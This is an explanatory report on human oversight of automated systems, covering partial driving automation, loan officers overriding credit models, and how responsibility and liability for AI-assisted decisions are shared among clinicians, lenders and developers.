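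These figures describe a car and its driver together. A system that drivers correct once every 500 miles can have an excellent crash record and still be dangerous to anyone who stops watching. To check the model itself, a driver would need to know how often other people have to intervene, and on which roads. Crash counts may also be incomplete. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum.

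IIHS-HLDI reports that Waymo's cars, which have no driver supervising them, crash less often than human drivers do. This supports the use of driverless cars on the roads where Waymo operates, but it is not evidence that people can supervise partial automation.

### Rules and investigations in late 2026

The United States has no federal performance standard for driver monitoring. In March 2026 the NTSB, which can recommend rules but not make them, asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require monitoring that limits disengagement and misuse. It also asked for rules on recording what the automation was doing before a crash. NHTSA had planned to consider such rules but dropped the plan in 2025. The NTSB said it needed Ford's help even to establish that BlueCruise was on.

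NHTSA investigates individual systems. It had three inquiries into BlueCruise pending when the NTSB reported. In October 2025 it opened one into 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, after 58 reports of traffic violations that included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to a Xinhua report on Sina Auto (新浪汽车). In six of the crashes, a car had entered a junction on a red light. A separate inquiry concerns whether the software fails to warn drivers when its cameras can't see well, which drivers need to know to supervise it. In June 2026 the agency began investigating the death of a 76-year-old woman in Katy, Texas, whose home was hit by a Tesla reportedly using driver assistance. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) counts nearly 50 special investigations into such Tesla crashes since 2016.

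In Europe, the main dispute is over the same Tesla system. *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Netherlands provisionally approved it in April 2026 and nearly a dozen countries followed. Finland did so in November. Tesla renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe because of regulators' concerns. EU countries may vote on 15 December on whether to approve it for the whole bloc.

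RDW concluded that the system is at least as safe as other driver assistance systems. It bases its case on more than 1,000 test runs over 18 months and on strict monitoring of the driver, and it has required Tesla to report monthly instead of annually. ETSC objects that nobody has published independent evidence of a safety benefit, or shown that drivers stay attentive over months of ordinary use. RDW says some of the information is too commercially sensitive to release. Dutch drivers therefore have to trust RDW's conclusion, even though RDW tells them that they remain responsible and must always be in control.

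### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

British law separates the two kinds of driving. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to step in. The person in the driving seat is called a "user-in-charge". While the authorised feature is driving, she is immune from prosecution for how the car drives, so she would not be committing an offence if it ran a red light. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible for how the car drives, and regulators can fine it or suspend the authorisation.

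The user keeps some duties, such as insuring the car and making sure children wear seat belts. She must also stay fit to drive, because the car can issue a "transition demand", a request to take over within a set period. Her immunity ends when that period ends. The law requires the demand to be noticeable and to give her enough time to respond, but "enough time" will be hard to define if some people respond in two seconds and others in 25.

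The Act also makes it an offence to market a car in a way that could confuse people about whether it can drive itself. The government aims to have the whole scheme working in the second half of 2027. The scheme gives no immunity to drivers of Level 2 cars, including those using BlueCruise, which the government has allowed drivers to use hands-free on British motorways since 2023.

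## Loan officers and credit scores

A loan officer has far more time to decide than a driver. She can question the applicant, call a supplier and leave a doubtful case until the next day, though it may be years before she learns how the loan turned out.

### From application to decision

A bakery owner applying for a loan sends accounts and bank statements, and the lender adds a credit bureau's report. The lender then uses software it has built or bought to turn these into a score. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) describes US car lenders that use a standard bureau score alongside a custom one from an outside company, then sort applicants into tiers that help set the price of the loan.

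Lenders usually let someone adjust the score. In *Managers versus Machines*, Harding and Vasconcelos (2022) studied a large US commercial bank whose scorecard rates businesses from 1 (low risk) to 15 (high risk). A manager reviews the rating and can change it, which bankers call "notching". The bank bases its lending decision on the final rating.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a Chinese small-business lender whose officers have even more discretion. The lender's model draws on over 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. The lender then assigns the application at random to an officer, who talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. The officer has to record the reasons for the decision and anything new learned from the conversation.

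These records amount to an override log, which a lender needs to find out whether its officers' changes help. Some systems don't keep one. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with a credit-scoring platform that did not save users' adjustments, so they had to infer the adjustments from the amounts lent.

For the bakery owner's application, the officer's view might look like this:

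| Step | What she sees | What would help her check the model |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Grade 4 out of 6 | The default rate for grade 4, and the validation results |
| Recommendation | Refuse | How often such recommendations were right |
| Her decision | A box for her reasons | How her earlier overrides turned out |
| Outcome | Nothing for years | Whether refused applicants would have repaid |

Loan officers know things that the model doesn't. *The Incentive Effect of IT* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2013) describes loan officers in Colombia who estimate a restaurant's sales by counting the tables served at lunchtime and multiplying by the average price of a meal. Notes written by loan officers in China mention a son who is willing to help with repayments, and a rise in debt that came from renovating a house. Models can use some of this knowledge. For example, the Colombian bank's score included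 officers' ratings of how well the owner understood the business.

The information in the right-hand column is harder to get, even for the bank. Harding and Vasconcelos had 37,449 ratings from nine years but only 359 defaults, or about 40 a year across the whole portfolio, so a single manager would see very few. The Chinese lender cannot study the applications it refused, because it understands privacy law to forbid keeping them.

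### The arithmetic of overrides

Suppose an officer overrides the model n times, and a share q of those overrides is right. Each right override turns a wrong decision into a correct one, and each wrong override does the reverse. The net gain in correct decisions is

nq − n(1 − q) = n(2q − 1).

A loan officer's overrides improve on a credit model's decisions only if she picks cases in which the model is wrong more often than right. If she makes 60 overrides and 40 are right, she adds a net 20 correct decisions. If only 30 are right, she adds none. If the model is right 80% of the time and she overrides 60 cases at random, only about 12 of her overrides will be right, for a net loss of about 36 correct decisions.

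The size of each mistake also matters to a bank. For example, it might earn 1 unit on a loan that the borrower repays and lose 10 on a default.

| 60 overrides, 40 of them right | Correct decisions | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Lending when the model recommended refusal | +20 | 40 × 1 − 20 × 10 = −160 |
| Refusing when the model recommended lending | +20 | 40 × 10 − 20 × 1 = +380 |

At these costs, lending is profitable only if at least 91% of borrowers repay, so overriding approvals saves money if more than 9% of the applicants the officer refuses would have defaulted. An officer who is right equally often when overriding approvals and refusals can therefore save money on the approvals and lose money on the refusals.

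Because of selective feedback, the bank can eventually fill in the first row from its records but not the second. Even the first row is uncertain for a single officer. If she was right in 40 of 60 cases, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 77%.

### Letting lenders adjust the score

Costello and colleagues tested whether giving lenders more discretion helps. They studied 428 companies that let business customers pay for goods later and used a platform called Credit2B to judge the risk. A neural network gave each customer a score from 0 to 100 and recommended a credit limit. On 30 November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the lenders got a slider that let them raise or lower the limit.

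The slider made the gap between the amounts they lent and the recommended limits grow by 18% more than it grew for the other lenders. They made many small cuts and a few large increases, and did not lend more in total.

Over the next two months, late payments fell by 13% more among the lenders with the slider. Almost all of the improvement came from private companies without social media accounts, about which the model presumably had little information. The slider made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private ones with social media accounts. When several suppliers competed for the same customer, lenders with the slider had worse payment records than those without it.

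Some of the lenders behind those last results may have accepted late payers deliberately to win sales, since orders rose far more for the lenders with the slider. Costello and colleagues could not link the extra orders to particular customers, so this is a guess. But the possibility is a reason for banks to be careful about counting every override that ends in a late payment as a failure of judgment.

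Lenders without the slider could often depart from the recommendation too, so the experiment compared more discretion with less. Lenders with the slider also got an email and a webinar telling them to use their private information, and this prompt may have helped as much as the slider. Two months is also a short time to judge credit, though this matters less for trade debts than for a five-year loan.

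### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which loan evaluators first made their own decision, then saw an algorithm's recommendation and made a final one. The researchers varied how much information the evaluators had about the applicant and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. The final decisions were better than those the evaluators or the algorithm made alone.

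This result is better than those of most of the experiments with physicians. Lu told ASU News in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the algorithm was already very accurate and that the gains came from people correcting its mistakes in a fairly small number of cases. Decisions got worse when evaluators disagreed with the algorithm too often.

According to Lu, showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons barely changed how often they disagreed with it, but made their overrides more selective. Overrides were most successful when the reasons seemed to contradict each other or the case. For example, an officer might doubt a recommendation to refuse the bakery if the main factors on the screen were low debts and a perfect repayment record. Together, people and the algorithm refused fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones.

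*To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, a summary of related research, reports that an algorithm's explanations added value when evaluators had rich information about the applicant and reduced it when they had little. It also describes a microloan experiment by Lu and Zhang with a similar pattern. Evaluators brought the default rate below the algorithm's own only when they had both a lot of information and the algorithm's explanations.

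Paravisini and Schoar's experiment suggests another reason to make people decide first. They worked with BancaMia, a Colombian bank whose local committees decide on small-business loan applications and can pass difficult ones to a regional manager. Some committees saw a new credit score when they began discussing an application. Others had to reach a provisional decision first, knowing they would then see the score.

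Committees with the score referred half as many applications to the regional manager as those without it, and default rates did not change. In the group that decided before seeing the score, about 75% of the increase in decisions came at that first stage. These committees had no new information yet, but they knew their colleagues would soon be able to tell from the score whether the case had been easy. The score was therefore partly a check on the committees, although human oversight usually means that people check the algorithm.

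### From people to AI to both

The lender that Chen and colleagues studied has tried all three arrangements. Its officers made the decisions from 2016 to 2020, and the model made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The lender then brought officers back, partly because regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so it could no longer cover high risks by charging more. It also wanted to lend to customers whose prospects were harder to judge from data.

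The researchers analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The officers had approved 61% of these loans even though the model recommended refusing them.

| Average per loan | Model's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Estimated profit | 12,109 yuan | 13,153 yuan |

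On average, the officers' overrides raised estimated profit by about 0.2% of the amount lent, but they lowered it on 43% of the loans. The worst overrides cost more than the best ones earned, so a manager who counted only how many had helped would overrate the officers.

Even the small average gain is doubtful, because nobody knows what would have happened under the model's terms. Chen and colleagues assumed that each borrower would have been just as likely to default. In a published discussion of the paper, also titled *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Miao Liu (2026) objects that this assumption hides the most harmful overrides. If an officer doubles a loan and the borrower defaults because of it, the calculation assumes the borrower would also have defaulted on the model's smaller loan. The officers approved credit limits 27% larger on average, so such cases could matter.

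Chen and colleagues reply in part by repeating the analysis on loans with little risk of default, where their findings about what makes overrides better or worse still hold. But the repeated analysis cannot show how often the larger loans led to repayment problems. The sample also leaves out every application that an officer refused. The company told the researchers that officers rarely refuse applicants whom the model would accept. Liu suggests counting those refusals, since the omission would be minor if they were under 5% of cases but serious at 20% or 30%.

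Profit is also a narrow measure of whether a lending decision was good. The lender recovers most of its money even from borrowers who pay late, partly by contacting their relatives and business associates to shame the borrowers. An override can therefore look successful in the lender's accounts even if the loan was bad for the borrower.

### Where machines outperform underwriters

The strongest evidence for leaving people out of lending decisions comes from US car loans. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2020), in *Rise of the Machines*, analysed 140,000 applications that a lender had randomly assigned to human underwriters or to an algorithm. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate.

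The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that people and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the algorithm did better on risky and complicated ones. This counts against the common practice of automating easy cases and sending hard ones to a person. A case can be hard because it involves a lot of data, which favours the algorithm, or because the data leave out something important, which favours the person.

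Incentives explain part of the gap. Car lenders compete for each loan, and according to Chen and colleagues' account of the study, human underwriters had reason to set prices too low to win it. The experiment also compared people with an algorithm and didn't test the algorithm with a human reviewer, so it doesn't show that reviewers would make the algorithm's decisions worse.

The result may also depend on stable conditions. Khoei compared automated and human underwriting within the same US car lenders before and after the COVID-19 pandemic began. Lenders automated many more decisions above certain credit scores, so she could compare similar borrowers on either side of those scores. Before the pandemic, automated and human-underwritten loans performed about equally well. After it began, defaults on automated loans rose relative to those on human-underwritten loans.

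The underwriters had responded to the news by approving smaller and shorter loans, and seem to have allowed for coming layoffs and for credit scores that payment holidays had inflated. They knew without accuracy figures that a model trained on 2018 data might be wrong about April 2020. This is one of the few cases in which people without outcome data seem to have recognised that a model as a whole had become unreliable. The problem was unusually easy to recognise because its cause was in the news, which would not be true of a slow change in the finances of bakeries, for example.

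Part of the difference may be due to interest rates, which also rose on the automated loans and could have made borrowers more likely to default. Lenders moved only a little work back to people during the pandemic because they had too few underwriters. To have human review available in an emergency, a bank has to keep paying underwriters in ordinary years.

### Useful and harmful overrides

Chen and colleagues' data show when officers' changes tended to help. The figures below show how much the officers' contribution differed from that on other loans, in percentage points of the amount lent.

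| Circumstance | Difference |
|---|---|
| The officer's notes mention family support | +0.5 |
| The notes explain a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +0.4 |
| The officer approved the loan in the busiest hours of the day | −0.2 |
| The officer asked for documents the model had already processed | −0.5 |
| The officer was behind colleagues in loans approved | −0.7 |
| The officer and borrower came from the same hometown | −1.0 |
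| The borrower also owed money to other lenders | −1.5 |

Helpful overrides were often based on facts the model did not have, such as a borrower's explanation of a lawsuit that appeared in the data. This is consistent with Costello and colleagues' finding that discretion helped with companies that had little public information. An officer who only rereads a company's accounts does not gain this extra information.

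Loans did worse when the officer came from the borrower's hometown, probably because she was more lenient, even though she might be expected to know more about the borrower. Chen and colleagues attribute the results for multiple debts and repeated documents to officers' distrust of the algorithm. That is plausible, but officers may also have asked for documents when a case already looked doubtful.

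People also tend to give their own knowledge the wrong weight. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an overview of recent research, describes experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people took roughly the same weighted average of their own forecast and the algorithm's every time. Suppose the model estimates the bakery's risk of default at 10%, the officer estimates it at 40%, and she settles on 25%. That may be far too low if she has just learned that the bakery's largest customer has left, but it is probably too high if she only has a bad feeling. Telling people in the experiments which inputs the algorithm used helped them judge when they had information it lacked. A bank could show loan officers a short list of these inputs on the screen.

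Pay may also affect officers' judgment. In July 2024 the Chinese lender began to base officers' evaluations equally on the number of loans they approved and on the default rate. Afterwards, information about family support and business prospects added more value, and hometown ties no longer had a significant effect. But officers' apparent distrust of the algorithm did more damage than before, perhaps because people who feel responsible for the result rely more on themselves. The lender made the change for everyone at once, so something else could have caused these shifts.

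Some of the adjustments officers make could be built into the model. Harding and Vasconcelos trained algorithms to predict the managers' final ratings from the bank's records, and the predictions were right more than 95% of the time. Most of the managers' adjustments therefore followed patterns in data the bank already had. The study did not test whether the adjustments made the ratings more accurate, which would have been difficult with so few defaults.

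Loan officers' own sources of information, such as written applications, can also become less useful. *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process* describes an experiment in which 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 microloan applications, some of which applicants had written with a language model. When 15–30% of applications were written this way, evaluators approved more good borrowers. At 60–75%, the applications looked so alike that evaluators put in less effort and refused more people, including good borrowers, without avoiding more defaults. An officer may therefore learn more by phoning a business than by reading its covering letter.

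### When a score counts as the decision

European data protection law restricts decisions about individuals that rest solely on automated processing and have serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. In December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, the Court of Justice of the European Union limited how far a lender can avoid this rule by having an officer sign each decision.

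A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

Automated decisions are still lawful under some conditions, for example if the applicant has given explicit consent. She must then be able to ask for a person to intervene, give her side and contest the result. The ruling doesn't specify how many overrides would show real human judgment. But if officers followed the score in 995 of 1,000 logged cases, the bank will find it hard to argue that the officers made the decisions. The rule protects individuals, so it could cover a baker who trades under her own name but not a bakery that is a limited company.

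In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case of a customer in Austria who had been refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data in the assessment. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the outcome might help. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or regulator must see the information and weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the applicant's right to an explanation.

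The loan officer may benefit indirectly, because a bank that has to explain a score to an applicant needs an explanation its own staff can understand. But the ruling concerns one person's result, and it gives neither the officer nor the applicant a right to know how many people with the same score go on to default.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, as they stood in 2025, a lender that refused an applicant had to give her the specific main reasons or tell her that she could ask for them, however automated the decision was. Telling her only that her score was too low was not enough. Small businesses had similar rights.

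The official commentary on the regulation also covered lenders that combine a score with an officer's judgment. If an applicant failed at the scoring stage, the reasons for refusal had to come from the factors in the score. If the officer refused an applicant who had passed, the reasons had to come from what the officer considered. An officer who overrides an approval therefore needs a reason she can put in writing, which should discourage refusals based on a bad feeling.

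When a loan officer follows the score and refuses an application, the software can supply the reasons, such as "too many recent credit applications". These reasons help the applicant find an error in her file and help the officer check the case, but they don't help either of them check the model.

### Bank model validation

Banks have long checked models centrally. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance that became the standard reference for US banks. It called for people independent of a model's developers to examine its design, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with actual outcomes. The guidance also covered models bought from vendors, even if the vendor kept the details secret.

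The guidance treated overrides as evidence about the model. If staff override it often, or if their overrides consistently improve the results, the model probably needs revision. If a loan officer keeps approving bakeries that the model would refuse, and those bakeries consistently repay their loans, the bank should therefore change the model. The bank can find such a pattern only if it logs her overrides and tracks whether the loans are repaid.

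The guidance was not binding, and supervisors have since eased some expectations. In October 2025 the OCC told community banks that it did not require them to validate their models every year and that they could fit validation to their size and risks. That saves a small bank money, but its loan officers may use a score for longer before anyone compares it with repayments.

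## Responsibility of the person in the loop

A loan officer may have to answer for a bad loan even if her bank has gone years without comparing its credit scores with repayments. Whether that is fair depends on what she could have done and known. People normally blame someone for a harm only if that person had some control over it and either knew it was likely or was at fault for not knowing. A driver who runs a red light while hunting for his phone is to blame even though he does not know the light is red.

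Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues start from a similar account of responsibility in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). They treat reducing risk as the main purpose of human oversight, and argue that a person can do this only if she meets four conditions.

- Causal power. She can change what the system does or what happens as a result. A stop button that does not work gives her no such power, and neither does an override that everyone ignores.
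- Access to the relevant knowledge. She knows that a risk is present and which action would reduce it. Her knowledge can be incomplete, as long as it is enough for the task.
- Self-control. She can choose an action and carry it out. Someone who is exhausted or drunk may be unable to, and so may someone whose task is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander.
- Fitting intentions. She wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other interests. An overseer who can't be bothered fails this condition, as does one who uses the position to discriminate.

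Sterz and colleagues define moral responsibility by the first three conditions, so in their account an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. If an institution appoints an overseer but gives her no way to know that a model is failing, she can't protect anyone from the failure, and it is unfair to blame her for it.

The definition needs an addition to cover culpable ignorance. Suppose a hospital sends its physicians a one-page notice that the sepsis model is unreliable before the first blood count, and one of them throws it away unread. Taken literally, the definition excuses her, because she lacked the knowledge when it mattered. Philosophers usually trace the blame in such cases to an earlier choice, and she had enough control and knowledge when she threw the notice away. The same reasoning applies to a driver who could not react in time because he had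 chosen to drink.

Responsibility in this sense comes in degrees, and several people can share it. A hospital that knew about a fault and kept quiet can share the blame with a physician who ignored an obviously sick patient. Sterz and colleagues warn against treating their definition as a legal one, since legal definitions of responsibility vary by field and country.

### The conditions on a ward, in a car and in a bank

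| Condition | Physician with a sepsis alert | Driver using partial automation | Loan officer with a credit grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Can choose the treatment but not the alert threshold | Can brake or steer, if there is time | Can usually override the grade |
| Knowledge of the case | Good, if she can examine the patient | Good, if she is watching the road | Good, if she talks to the borrower |
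| Knowledge of the model | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Self-control | Depends on her workload | Hard to keep up on a long drive | Good |
| Intentions | Good, though fear of blame can distort them | Good | Mixed, if her pay depends on approvals |

Clinicians, drivers and loan officers know much more about the case than about the model, so it is fairer to blame them for ignoring evidence about a case than for failing to notice that a model is unreliable.

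For example, a 30-year-old patient has sepsis, and the model raises no alert. The physician is at fault if she sent him home because there was no alert, even though he had a high fever and falling blood pressure, which were good evidence of sepsis. If his symptoms were vague and she took the lack of an alert as mild reassurance, the larger fault lies with whoever knew that the model misses most cases in young patients and did not tell her.

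A driver has less time than a clinician or loan officer, and more trouble staying attentive. She is to blame for picking up her phone, since she knows that it is dangerous whatever the car's software can do. It is much harder to blame a sober, attentive driver who loses a second or two because she expected the car to brake, especially if the manual contained no warning that it might not. When a car needs no supervision, British law similarly gives the person in the driving seat immunity for how the car drives.

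Loan officers have time to investigate, but their employers may give them conflicting aims. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a personnel manager who must both hire the best candidates and correct unfairness in the software that ranks them. A loan officer has a similar conflict if she must catch overrated borrowers but earns a bonus for each loan. She may also have less power to override the software than she appears to. Sterz and colleagues distinguish between an option that is unattractive, for example because it would annoy a manager, and one that would make no difference. An officer who avoids overrides because they annoy her manager still bears some responsibility, but she bears very little if her manager reverses every override.

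### Moral crumple zones and liability sinks

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone", which critics have applied to the Uber operator in Tempe. It compares a person who shields a system and the company behind it from blame to the part of a car that folds up in a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand at high altitude. Years of automated flying had given them little practice at this, and they made serious mistakes. Elish objected that public accounts concentrated on the pilots' errors and neglected automation's part in them.

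In 2024, Tom Lawton and colleagues similarly warned that clinicians could become "liability sinks", who absorb the legal consequences of an AI system they neither control nor fully understand. If the system recommends a treatment and the clinician only gives it a quick sense check, she has little influence over the recommendation but remains legally accountable for the decision.

Clinicians may not have to pay compensation themselves. Hospitals in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) normally pay compensation for their employees' negligence, and most US physicians carry malpractice insurance. But a claim can lead to months of investigation, higher premiums or trouble with a licensing board.

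Someone in a moral crumple zone can still deserve part of the blame, as the Uber operator did for not watching the road. Comparing a person's share of the blame with her share of the control helps to decide whether the blame is fair. The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* had to do this when it divided the fault between driver and manufacturer. After the Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged only the operator, although investigators also blamed Uber's safety procedures.

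### Tools that professionals cannot inspect

One reply to these worries is that professionals have always relied on tools they cannot fully inspect. A physician who orders a potassium test usually doesn't know how the analyser works and has never measured its error rate. She is still responsible for what she does with the result, so it may seem odd to excuse her when the number comes from an AI model.

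The comparison is good, but it depends on what happens in the laboratory. US laboratories must verify a test's accuracy before they report patients' results, and they run control samples to catch a faulty machine. For many tests, an outside body also sends them samples to see whether they get the right answer. The laboratory prints a normal range beside the result and rejects or flags damaged samples. The physician can trust the number without checking the analyser because other people have checked it.

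In Everson and colleagues' survey, a third of the hospitals using predictive models neither tested nor monitored most of them. A physician would be wrong to trust those models as she trusts her laboratory, but her screen may display both numbers in the same way.

The laboratory comparison also supports sharing the blame. If a potassium result is wrong and the physician had no reason to doubt it, investigators will look mainly at the laboratory. But the physician would be at fault if she treated a healthy-looking patient for an extreme value without repeating the test. The same standard could apply to an AI output that plainly contradicts the patient's condition.

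### Blame as a motive for care

Another reply is that responsibility makes people careful. If nobody could blame the loan officer for a bad loan, she might approve whatever the system recommended. Sterz and colleagues accept that accountability can make overseers more attentive and better motivated. They also point out that it can add stress, and that people may avoid overriding a system if they then have to file a report and fear they can't explain themselves.

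Chen and colleagues studied a Chinese lender that began to judge loan officers partly on defaults. When it did, there were signs of less favouritism but more harmful distrust of the model.

The effect depends on which mistakes an institution punishes. Suppose a physician thinks there is a probability w that the system's recommendation is wrong. She expects a penalty F if she follows a wrong recommendation, and a penalty R if she rejects a right one. To keep her expected penalty as low as possible, she should reject the recommendation only if

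w × F > (1 − w) × R,

which means when w is above R / (R + F). If the penalties are equal, she should reject it when she is more than 50% sure that it is wrong. If a mistaken rejection costs her three times as much as mistaken obedience, the figure rises to 75%. A physician who is 60% sure that the system is wrong will then follow it, even if both mistakes would do the patient equal harm and the patient would be better off if she refused.

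Penalties can also encourage overtreatment. Most of the sepsis model's alerts are false, but a physician who expects blame for missed sepsis but not for unnecessary antibiotics has good reason to treat every patient the model flags.

Blame can therefore encourage a physician to examine a patient again or read the chart properly, but she still cannot find an accuracy figure that nobody has calculated.

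### Relying on a tool that nobody has checked

A user may also be at fault for relying on a tool that she knows nobody has checked. The American Medical Association, the largest organisation of US physicians, warns its members in *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it* that their risk of liability will probably increase if they rely on AI whose developer has not been open about it.

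This is the most convincing of the three replies, because it bases the fault on a decision the user did control. A physician in her own practice who downloads an untested diagnostic app and treats patients on its advice can't defend herself by saying she didn't know how accurate it was. She could have waited for evidence or used an established method.

The argument is weaker if the physician had no choice. She can't turn off the hospital's sepsis alert and may have no other source of early warnings, but she can still report her doubts and give the alert little weight. It also matters whether she had any sign that the model was unchecked. An employee may reasonably assume that a hospital has tested the software it installs, just as it tests its other equipment. If she asks for the validation results and learns that there are none, that assumption is no longer reasonable. Unfortunately, this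 gives a cautious employee a reason not to ask.

### The state medical boards' policy

US state medical boards license and discipline physicians. *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, a policy adopted by the Federation of State Medical Boards in April 2024, holds that the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should be accountable for any harm. The policy is not binding, as JD Supra notes, but it suggests how the boards are likely to judge complaints.

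To assess an AI tool's reliability, physicians should know about its design, training data and outputs. A physician who follows a recommendation should be able to give a reason, and simply doing what the AI suggests may fall below the standard of care even if the patient recovers. A physician who departs from the recommendation should document why. Normally, the reason should be that following it would not have met the standard of care.

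FSMB does not want to ban models that are too complex for people to understand. The physician need not explain such a model step by step, but FSMB still expects her to offer a "reasonable interpretation" of how the model reached its output. Models' explanations often fail to reflect what they did, so a physician could meet this requirement with an account that is plausible but wrong. Asking her how the output compared with her own findings would be more useful, because she can answer that honestly.

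The duty to document could also take a lot of time. FSMB says that physicians cannot ignore a tool's output and that the record must show how they used it. With the sepsis model, a physician who correctly rejected the false alerts would have to write roughly six explanations for every correct alert. She would probably paste in the same sentence each time.

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) proposes that boards scrutinise physicians more closely as a tool's functions come closer to the practice of medicine, because the risk to patients increases. This makes sense for judging a physician's decision to use the tool, but it is less fair for judging whether she caught its errors, because a tool that does more of the diagnosis leaves her with less independent knowledge of the case.

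The AMA objected to the policy. Jesse Ehrenfeld, speaking for the association, told Law360 that the policy created a new duty and would make the physician "solely liable", whereas the AMA believes in shared liability. His reading goes further than the policy's text, because a physician can be ultimately responsible to her licensing board while a court orders the developer to pay compensation. The boards emphasize physicians partly because they can discipline a physician but have no authority over a software company. Still, the boards expect physicians to know things that developers may not tell them. That expectation will become harder to meet on 28 December 2026, when HTI-5 ends the federal requirement that developers of records software supply details such as a model's training data.

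### The AMA's framework of October 2026

The AMA's own framework, published on 29 October 2026, assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and the health care organisations that deploy AI. The AMA wants accountability to rest with whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm, according to *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026). *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's argument that physicians should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from clinical AI when much of its development and deployment is outside their control.

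This principle fits the moral argument fairly well. For example, the sepsis model's scores are unreliable in a patient's first hour. The developer can add a warning to the screen for every hospital at once, and a hospital can tell its emergency staff to ignore early scores. A physician can do nothing about the problem if she has never heard of it, but once she sees the warning, she is the person best placed to examine the patient.

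In November the American Medical Association (AMA) called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that the AMA also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires physicians to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation to be responsible for harmful errors. In one of its examples, an AI product makes a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician may be unable to verify those inputs.

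The phrase "as intended" could undermine the protection. A developer can state that it intends physicians to review every output independently. A physician who missed an error would then arguably not have used the product as intended, and would lose her protection in the cases where the AMA wants it to apply. A law would have to define what a reasonable review involves, given the time and information she had.

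Like the AMA, which represents physicians, other groups want the burden to fall elsewhere. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how their products perform, according to Bettelheim. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. The AMA's demand for compulsory insurance is an important part of its proposal because injured patients could have nobody to claim from if lawmakers protected physicians without making someone else pay.

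For now, health care providers carry most of the liability. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told Tanner that providers are liable in most US states when something goes wrong with a tool they use. He also described a "standoff" between health systems and leading AI companies over who will be responsible for AI agents, which act with less supervision. Utah is considering shared liability. Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals there, has obtained malpractice insurance. Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for the AI systems they design, train and deploy.

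### Negligence when a clinician follows or rejects an output

An injured patient who sues a clinician for negligence has to prove that the clinician's care fell below a reasonable standard and that this caused the harm. A bad outcome alone is not enough. If the dispute concerns an AI output, the court's questions will depend on what the clinician did.

| | The output was right | The output was wrong |
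|---|---|---|
| She followed it | No harm from relying on it | Was it reasonable to rely on this tool for this patient? |
| She rejected it | Did she have a good reason, and would following it have prevented the harm? | No harm from rejecting it |

*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) explains how English law approaches these questions. In the leading case, *Bolam* (1957), a patient suffered severe injuries during electroconvulsive therapy because doctors had not restrained him or given him a muscle relaxant. Medical opinion on both precautions was divided, and the court found no negligence. Under *Bolam*, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did as proper. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords added that this opinion must have a logical basis, which includes having weighed the risks and benefits.

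Together, the two cases give a clinician some protection if she uses a model the way many competent colleagues do. But if those colleagues all adopted it without asking for evidence, a court could find the common practice illogical. A clinician who uses an unapproved device is in a much worse position, because doing so is, according to Berz, strong evidence of negligence.

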